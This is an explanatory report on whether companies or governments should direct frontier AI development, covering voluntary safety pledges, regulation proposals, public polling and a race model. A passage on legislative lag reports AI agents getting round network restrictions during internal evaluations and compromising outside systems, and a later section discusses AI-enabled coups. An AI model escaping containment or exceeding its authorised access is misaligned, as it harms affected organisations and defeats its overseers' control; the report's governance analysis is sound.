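# Who Should Set the Direction of AI Development: Companies, Governments and the Record of Voluntary Safety Commitments

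## Who decides how AI is developed, and what a voluntary commitment is

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, analyse images and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called developers. Governments buy the products and have begun to pass laws about them, but developers mostly decide what the next model will be able to do, when customers will get it and what safeguards it will have.

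Since 2023 developers have also made public promises about safety, often at a government's request, while legislators were still working on binding rules. People disagree about whether companies or governments should decide how AI is developed, and about whether these promises have made up for slow legislation.

### Who takes which decision

Setting the direction of AI means deciding which capabilities to build, how fast, with what safeguards and for whose use. At a typical AI company, the chief executive and the heads of research decide how much computing power a new model gets, what data it learns from and which skills, such as programming or biology, the training will favour.

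The same executives set the pace of development, but they have less freedom than their titles suggest, partly because developers sign contracts for computing power that run years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Competition also limits executives' choices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Each could slow his own company but not the other's, and a developer that paused alone might lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

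A developer's staff choose what to test a model for, usually under a safety framework, which is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to examine a model. They can warn the company or publish their concerns, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, at most developers they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

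Management again decides whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of these policies, quotes one developer that gives oversight of its frontier models to a board of four of its own officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The company's rules require it to restrict the release of a model that lacks the required safeguards and to pause further development of a model it cannot secure. The reviewers gave the company 90% for having such a committee, 75% for its go/no-go rules and 0% on whether it assigns a responsible person to each key risk.

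Decisions about a new model need oversight before its release, because a developer can first use it inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an independent board make the final decision on such internal use, based on a report from technical and governance staff. It also warns that much depends on who can disband or overrule that board, and cites OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Staff who object from lower down have even less power. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

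Developers also choose their customers, through contracts, prices and terms of use. This can put a company in an awkward position when a state depends on its service. Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, recall that Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, and that nobody was sure who had the final say over its use. They add that states still have leverage, such as US export controls on advanced chips.

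Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. In their summary, companies build AI and make the decisions, while evaluators check it. Investors could put a price on risk but more often reward speed, and governments can regulate only inside their borders. No structure connects these groups to one another.

### From a promise to a statute

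A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety practices that no statute requires a company to make. Under self-regulation, companies write, monitor and enforce their own rules. Under co-regulation, government sets goals and can enforce them, while companies or private bodies work out the details. A statutory rule is a legal duty that a public body or court can enforce. Where a measure falls between a voluntary commitment and a statutory rule depends on the answers to four questions.

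| | Who writes the rule? | Who checks? | What happens on a breach? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with a government | Often nobody, or outsiders who read what the company publishes | Bad publicity, and possibly a case for deceiving the public | The company |
| Self-regulation | Companies, alone or through an industry body | The companies, or an auditor they hire | Whatever penalty the companies have agreed among themselves | The companies |
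| Co-regulation | Government sets the goals, companies or private bodies the detail | Private bodies, with a public authority behind them | The authority can step in and penalise | Government for the goals, companies for the detail |
| Statutory rule | The legislature, often with a regulator | A regulator or court | Fines, orders or other legal penalties | The legislature, or the regulator within its powers |

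Real measures rarely fit one row. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, known as the 2023 White House commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, pointed out that the announcement had no terms on enforcement or compliance, but that a company that broke its word might still have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the US consumer-protection agency and can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A voluntary commitment can therefore have legal consequences, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

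The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also reported as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, belongs in the self-regulation row. Leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted outside auditors and board oversight, but Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that each developer appoints its own auditor.

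California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) comes close to co-regulation. It requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, and a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework breaks state law. But each developer defines the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous.

Government involvement does not by itself bring a measure closer to statute. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which federal officials may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that participation is voluntary for developers. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Three months later, a coalition of advocates was still asking the president to publish the framework for these reviews, in ARI's *Coalition Letter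 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While such terms stay confidential, outsiders cannot answer even the simpler questions in the table.

Measures can also move along the scale over time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that legislators later made it binding. They hope AI will progress similarly, from publication, which one company can manage alone, to a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a model, and then to law. The 2023 promises were likewise meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. At the time, Ee and O'Brien wondered in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* whether these promises would help lead to regulation or hinder it. In the second case, called forestalling regulation, a company adopts a voluntary measure to make a stricter law less likely.

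### Why legislation lags

Legislatures are slow because members have to learn what a technology does, hear from the people it affects, agree on a text and find officials who can enforce it. Krasodomski and colleagues observe that the governance of technology is usually retroactive, and that boardroom decisions often come before parliamentary ones and carry more weight. This delay matters more with AI because models change within months. The 2023 White House commitments applied mainly to models more powerful than the best then on the market, which the companies listed as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Three years later, none of the five is near the frontier.

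Passing laws faster would solve only part of the problem, because of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but cannot yet know which effects will matter, so its rules may target the wrong thing. By the time the effects are clear, firms have invested and customers depend on the product, so change is slow and expensive.

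AI already offers an example of the early difficulty. The eight promises of 2023 included one on labels for AI-generated sound and images, but none on keeping a model contained while its developer tests it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. They compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, an outside company. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a UN scientific panel, report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the people running the tests needed two months, a legislator in 2023 had little chance of foreseeing the problem, and a statute covering the same eight subjects would have missed it too. The computing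 contracts illustrate the late difficulty, because a government that wanted slower development now would be asking companies to abandon commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Collingridge favoured making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than having governments wait. Krasodomski and colleagues raise a similar possibility for AI, with regulators issuing rules in small, frequent steps, much as software companies issue updates. This reasoning makes voluntary commitments attractive, because developers know more about their models than anyone else does and can revise a policy without waiting for a vote in parliament. But a company can loosen a promise as easily as it can improve one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found provisions for updating in all twelve safety frameworks that developers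 had published.

### The main pledges, 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the 2023 White House commitments, which 16 companies eventually join.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
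- May 2024: sixteen companies, and later four more, agree to publish safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments).
- 26 July 2024: Apple joins the 2023 commitments, in an announcement by the White House (2024).
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign.
- 2 June 2026: Trump's executive order invites developers to submit models for federal vetting before release.
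- September 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI promise outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee.
- 14 September 2026: Microsoft AI publishes a draft code of conduct for its own models.
- 29 September 2026: leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the 2026 accord.
- 4 December 2026: the Ditchley Foundation, in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), announces general principles to which participants from several developers contributed.

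### What would show that a promise filled the gap

The claim that a pledge filled the gap left by slow legislation requires evidence that companies changed their conduct, that they did so because of the pledge, and that the change lasted when it went against their interests.

Signing a commitment does not show that a company has changed its conduct, but anyone can check whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published the safety frameworks they promised. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind. The published frameworks are a measurable change in what companies disclose, but they do not show whether the companies' engineers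 now test models differently.

It is harder to show that a pledge caused a company's behavior, because that requires knowing what the company would have done without it. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot explain it. Deutscher notes that the six companies behind the 2026 accord had already adopted several of its recommended practices. Later laws also obscure a pledge's effect. Once SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, its continuing to publish one is weak evidence that the earlier promise had an effect. Better evidence would come from comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or from internal records showing that the pledge changed a decision.

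A promise to test a model is easy to keep if the test is quick and the model passes. Its durability becomes clear when a model fails shortly before its planned release and a rival is about to launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask a developer who can stop the release and whether the decision would hold if competitors carried on. They want a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has actually used or tested under independent observation, because they consider the power to stop only a claim until then.

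This is a demanding standard, and a pledge may fail it simply because nobody kept the records. Laws have to meet it too, since a regulator may never enforce a law, and companies may have changed their practices before it took effect. A pledge should be compared with the law that would have passed without it, rather than with an ideal statute. In the United States in 2023, there may well have been no such law.

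## The case for companies, the case for governments, and what the public says

The dispute is about who should make the final decision when speed and safety conflict. Almost nobody in this debate wants either companies or governments to have sole control of AI.

### Against company control

The argument from incentives has three premises:

1. Profit and competition reward a developer for releasing more capable models sooner.
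2. If a model does serious damage, most of the cost falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it.
3. Anyone who collects most of the gain from a risk and bears little of the loss will take more risk than the people exposed to it would accept.

If these are right, developers left to themselves will move faster, and with weaker safeguards, than the public would choose.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they asked governments to step in. They were among the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and they left the board when he returned. They were parties to the dispute, and it is a single case. But the structure that failed was stronger than what most developers have, because OpenAI had put a non-profit board in charge, with a duty to the organisation's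 mission rather than to investors.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argue from the history of internet platforms. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they attribute lost privacy, amplified misinformation and market concentration to business decisions that let firms keep the savings and left society with the consequences. They add that many of those firms are now in a position to dominate AI. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) addresses the need to make developers' decisions serve the public interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that companies still define the scope of their own oversight under the 2026 accord.

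Companies do suffer some of the consequences when they cause harm. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), the transcript of a 2018 talk, Jade Leung points out that they lose users and employees when a product offends public values, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently discovered. They also need working markets and a stable society as much as anyone does. This argument is strong when customers notice a harm and can trace it to a product. It is weaker for very large harms, because once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, any further damage costs its owners nothing. Leung herself said in the discussion after the talk that some companies care little about these questions and "get away with it". Formal models of races address whether a company that does care can hold back while its rivals press on.

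Mackenzie Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that decisions about frontier AI expose everyone to risk, and that authority over them should be representative, transparent and accountable. In her view, executives meeting in private fail all three tests and should not make these decisions, even if they are cautious. She cites Altman's view that AI's benefits, and the freedom it gives people, are worth some harm, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Wheeler and Baer ask who oversees those in charge, and call for an expert federal agency with enforceable rules, like the institutions that oversaw railroads and atomic power.

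Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, much as new drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

Austin's objection also applies to car and drug companies, whose heads are unelected and whose decisions can also kill strangers. Most people accept this because those companies work within limits that an elected legislature has set. Whether the law limits the risk a company may impose on others therefore matters more than whether its head is elected, and the law still does little to limit that risk for frontier AI. The objection is a good reason to have such limits, but it doesn't follow that officials should choose which models to train.

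The present US government also does poorly on Austin's test. She describes federal officials, as well as executives, making decisions in private without a vote in Congress. Her argument favours a legislative process and gives little support to whichever officials hold office.

### For company leadership

Leung's talk is still one of the clearest statements of the opposite view. She concluded that developers should lead at first and that others would follow. She argued that states are badly equipped to lead while the governance of AI is taking shape, because their laws treat technology as fixed, their authority stops at the border, and their officials lack the expertise to judge where AI is going. Developers, she argued, have that expertise, see new results as they come in and already operate across many countries. Their interest in profit can also push them toward rules that serve the public,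 since a company that ignores public concerns may face a badly designed law later.

Leung's best example came from biotechnology. Companies that make DNA to order began screening orders for signs of malicious use, though no law required it. The practice became US policy a couple of years after most American suppliers had adopted it. She never claimed that companies were sufficient, noting that they cannot pass laws and that monitoring often needs a third party.

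Eight years later, part of Leung's argument is dated, because she was talking about the formative stage and governments have since acquired laws and some expertise. The Hoover Institution (2026) notes that the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024 and that Californian and New York laws on frontier developers took effect in 2026. Leung later became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

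Her point about expertise has held up better. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, testing still happens in private, and outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely manage. Expertise is a reason to consult a company or compel it to share what it knows, but it does not settle who should decide. An aviation authority can ground an airline's aircraft even though the airline knows them better.

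On Leung's account, a company behaves well partly so that government will not impose something worse. Her case for companies therefore depends on a government that might plausibly act. If legislators announce that they will leave AI alone, the company loses one of its main reasons to lead responsibly.

Companies' global reach is also a limited advantage, because a multinational can apply one policy in fifty countries, but the policy binds only that company and its competitors may ignore it. States can coordinate without a world government. A commentary in Fortune (2026) offers the Financial Action Task Force as a model for AI. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short, which can make it harder for their banks to do business abroad.

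Libertarians defend company leadership on more general grounds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", under which a new product is lawful by default and anyone who wants to restrict it has to show the harm. One argument for this, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no official knows in advance which uses of a technology will prove valuable, and people find out by trying many things at once. On this view, a wrong guess does more harm in a national rule, which binds everybody, than at a single company, which loses money.

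The harm from delay is also hard to see. A patient who dies because an AI-designed drug came two years late will never appear in an accident report. And laws on fraud, negligence, discrimination and defective products already apply to AI companies once someone has suffered harm.

These arguments are strong for most uses of AI but weaker for the most dangerous capabilities, because trial and error only works if people survive the errors and can correct them. A court can order compensation for harm caused by a faulty medical chatbot, but not for a pandemic. Frontier development also provides few experiments to learn from, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and they tend to copy one another.

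An essay in City Journal uses history to support the libertarian case. It quotes a writer in The Atlantic who declared in 1881 that the railroads had outgrown the government, notes that every consequential technology becomes political, and recommends self-regulation as the most promising source of sensible measures. Six years after the Atlantic article, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, to control the railroads. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation and benefited from it.

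### Against state control

Kolko's complaint is an example of what economists call regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, describe it as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Of the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials discuss, as a channel of influence. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten named the industry's influence over academic research.

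Libertarians and critics on the left both warn of regulatory capture, but libertarians expect a captured agency to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, while critics on the left expect weak rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI developers say antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, prevents them from coordinating on safety, and they have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

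Regulatory capture is an argument against regulation only if a captured regulator is worse than none, since without a regulator the companies decide anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, explains how it could be worse. A federal law might require a few disclosures and bar the states from requiring more, which is called federal preemption. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval. The risk of capture is therefore mainly a reason to look closely at what a proposed law would forbid others, such as the states, from doing.

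Governments also lack information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, works through voluntary agreements with developers, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Such an agency may miss a real danger or restrict something harmless. Legislators could fix only part of this by giving the agency the right to demand records and the money to hire engineers, because developers do not fully understand their own models either. OpenAI, for example, took two months to recognise what its agents had done in 2026.

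The most serious objection to state control is that it could weaken a check on leaders' power. A government already commands the police and the army, but its leaders need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse. If AI can do much of their work, a leader who controls the most capable systems needs their cooperation far less. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument and warns that a head of government could use AI to seize or keep power illegally.

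A government in control of AI development may be less careful than the companies, although people who favour state control usually picture a more careful one. Austin recounts that Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

Davidson and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to company leaders, who could also use AI to take power and who face fewer formal checks than a president does. The objection also depends on the kind of power a government holds over AI. Nationalising the developers would let the state use their models, while an agency that may only block unsafe releases, and must defend its decisions in court, would not gain that ability. The objection therefore has much more force against state ownership of frontier AI than against a licensing agency, though an agency under political pressure could still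 use its veto to extract favours.

### Co-regulation, regulatory markets and public AI

Many proposals try to combine the companies' expertise with the government's authority. A popular model for this approach, known as co-regulation, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A writer in Lawfare argues that such bodies suit AI because the main problem is one of collective action, in which each company would accept a burden if its competitors had to carry it too. FINRA can impose the same burden on all the firms it regulates, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

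According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, but Austin points out that it has no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. In that form it would be self-regulation. A proposal published by CEPA, a policy institute, would have industry write the standards while government focuses on oversight. It borrows from a bill on cybersecurity for water utilities, but acknowledges that technology giants have far more influence over legislators than small water companies do. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, would add seats for civil society, creators and users, so that the regulator does not hear only from the companies it regulates.

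Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private regulators to compete. They proposed such regulatory markets in 2019 and again in 2023. The scheme works in four steps:

1. Government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
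4. Government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Because the regulators compete for clients, they have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to check a model. They can also pay engineers more than a public agency can. Government officials need to judge only the results.

The weak point is that developers choose their own regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose which agencies would rate their securities, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a lax regulator will lose its licence. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It is much harder for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one may both have perfect records for years before something goes badly wrong. Assigning regulators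 at random would at least stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, focus on who owns AI. In essays since 2023 and in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue for public AI, meaning models that public institutions build, under democratic control and open to inspection. These models would exist alongside commercial ones, giving people and governments an alternative whose builders do not need to make a profit. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public language model with published training methods and data sources.

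The main difficulty with public AI is cost, since few states could or would match what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. A public model some way behind the frontier would not stop a private company from building something dangerous, but it could improve regulation, because the state would employ people who know how to train models and do not work for the companies it oversees. Public AI also raises the worry about state power again, though an openly published model raises it much less than a secret one.

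### How five developers say they want to be governed

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five AI developers. The table shows the points on which the five developers differ most.

| | Power to stop a release | Outside checks | Levels of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test frontier models and block one that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment; 15 days to report the theft of a model | No preemption of state law unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal; possible agreements with China |
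| OpenAI | CAISI would become the central testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports in every state law | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a new body, which industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first on whether a company followed its own process | Federal lead on national security; no explicit position on preemption |
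| Microsoft (2023 statement) | A new regulator would license models for release and data centres for training | Outside testing as part of the licence | Advance notice of large training runs |
| Meta | No review before release; developers would share partly trained models and staff with government | No mention of audits | Cooperation between US developers and the US government |

The largest disagreement is over whether government should have the power to stop a release. Anthropic and Microsoft say it should, though Microsoft's position dates from 2023. Google's proposal looks like co-regulation but is milder than the comparison with other supervised industries suggests. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as both independent and voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Meta argues that the United States could lose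 its lead through a delay of even a month. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that the law should protect whistleblowers across the industry.

A company's proposal is weak evidence of what regulation it would accept. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, but OpenAI's current agenda, as Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, does not address whether the government's testing body could halt a release. A company also risks little by supporting a strict law that is unlikely to pass. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) suggested that the executives' grand plans might fail, given how often Congress has stalled on privacy and social media. A company's lobbying on a bill that could pass would be better evidence of its position.

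A company may benefit from the demanding rules it proposes. A developer with a large safety staff can meet strict rules more easily than a small competitor, and Pielemeier and colleagues note that some competitors have objected to the recent calls for regulation. But a rule that benefits Anthropic can also benefit the public. The proposals should face the same questions as anyone else's, including who appoints the assessors and whether the regulator can say no.

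### What Americans want, and whom they trust

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of adults who thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a lower share, 65%, at about the same time, possibly because it offered "about the right amount" as an answer, which 26% chose. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a figure of 76% from a University of Southern California survey in October 2026. The figure was 68% among Republicans and 73% among people who use AI every day.

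People also say they would accept slower progress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the AP-NORC Center, reports that 64% of adults held this view and 8% thought development was too slow. A second Quinnipiac University poll, from September 2026, found 86% in favour of independent safety standards, even if they slow development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in the same month that Americans wanted to slow development without halting it. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found 63% in favour of a pause, but in her summary the pause covers both AI development and data centre construction, which some people oppose because of their electricity bills.

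When pollsters only ask whether people support a safety measure, large majorities tend to say yes, because the measure sounds sensible and they give nothing up by supporting it. For example, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Making people choose between policies is a better test. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did this, and voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. However, the institute favours regulation, and pollsters can make the alternatives more or less attractive by how they write them.

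| Poll | Sample and date | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024; published April 2025 | Is your greater concern that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 people, February–March 2026 | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
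| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 US adults, 19–23 March 2026 | Is government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | No 74%, yes 13% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Which of two policies for advanced AI do you prefer? | Mandatory standards, against each alternative |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, published July 2026 | Do you support federal authority to block a risky system? | Yes 80% |
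| Labow (AP-NORC) | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Do you support independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development? | Yes 86% |
| Wall Street Journal, from Austin | Americans, cited October 2026 | Do you favour immediate federal regulation of AI? | Yes 57% |
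| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (University of Southern California) | 2,980 Americans, October 2026 | Is government doing too little to regulate AI? | Yes 76% |

The Pew study in the table also found that 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so many of the people who wanted more regulation must have doubted that the government would do it well. The study found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The two questions concern different tasks, so the three-point gap does not show that Americans trust companies more.

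The University of Southern California survey compared trust in companies and government, but only about the development of data centres. It found that 71% of respondents did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, against 59% for the national government. Government did better, but data centres raise local disputes over land, water and power, and someone may trust Washington on electricity prices but not on the safety of a frontier model. The national government is also a low standard for comparison, as Agsten and Bruine de Bruin note that it came last among 25 sectors in Gallup's 2025 ratings, below the pharmaceutical industry.

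Americans have no more faith in their politicians on this subject. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, and the rest are split almost evenly between trusting the Democrats, trusting the Republicans and trusting both equally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. These answers partly reflect what people think of the current president, and could change with the next one. Trust also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22% of Greeks did.

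Doubts about government do not make people want companies to write the rules. In the Verasight poll, 43% said that industry-drafted rules are meant mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are meant mainly to protect the public. The very high support for independent standards and independent review may reflect both kinds of distrust, since "independent" can mean independent of the companies, of politicians or of both. These polls do not show which body people have in mind. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were not sure.

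Public support has had less political effect than its size would suggest, and one reason may be that few people vote on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group that Alex Bores, a politician and advocate of AI regulation, had just launched. Voters of both parties said that the public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A legislator who ignores them on AI risks little at the next election, while the companies care about the details of a bill and can afford to lobby on it.

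## Models of when competing companies keep a safety promise

A company may want to keep a safety promise and still break it, because keeping it would mean losing to a rival. Economists study this problem with game theory, which works out what each party would do, given what it wants and what it expects the others to do. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real company, but they help identify the pressures to break a promise, and their predictions can be tested against the record of real pledges.

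### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later work on AI races often starts from. It has six quantities:

- n is the number of teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.
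- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the teams' enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- Δ is the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Each team's score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

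In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But the cut also makes its AI riskier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, it keeps full safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

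If these two teams promise each other full safety and both keep the promise, each can expect a payoff of 0.5, twice the 0.25 they get in equilibrium. But each has an incentive to break the promise, because a team that secretly lowers its safety to 0.82 wins about two times in three and raises its own expected payoff to 0.54.

When every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ matters. To draw level, the second team has to set its safety Δ below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is large enough. A team far ahead can afford to be careful. For µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

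| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger in this model. But more teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. More information also raises the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Enmity may be the easiest factor to change, and they suggest joint projects and shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a pledge to share the winnings.

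The model fits frontier AI in that there are few developers, they expect large rewards for leading, and safety work takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. But the model assumes a single race in which each developer chooses its level of safety once, while real developers release one AI system after another. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Competition can favour safety when buyers care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI, and finds that competing over safety leads them to invest more in it, although strong competition also reduces the profits that pay for it.

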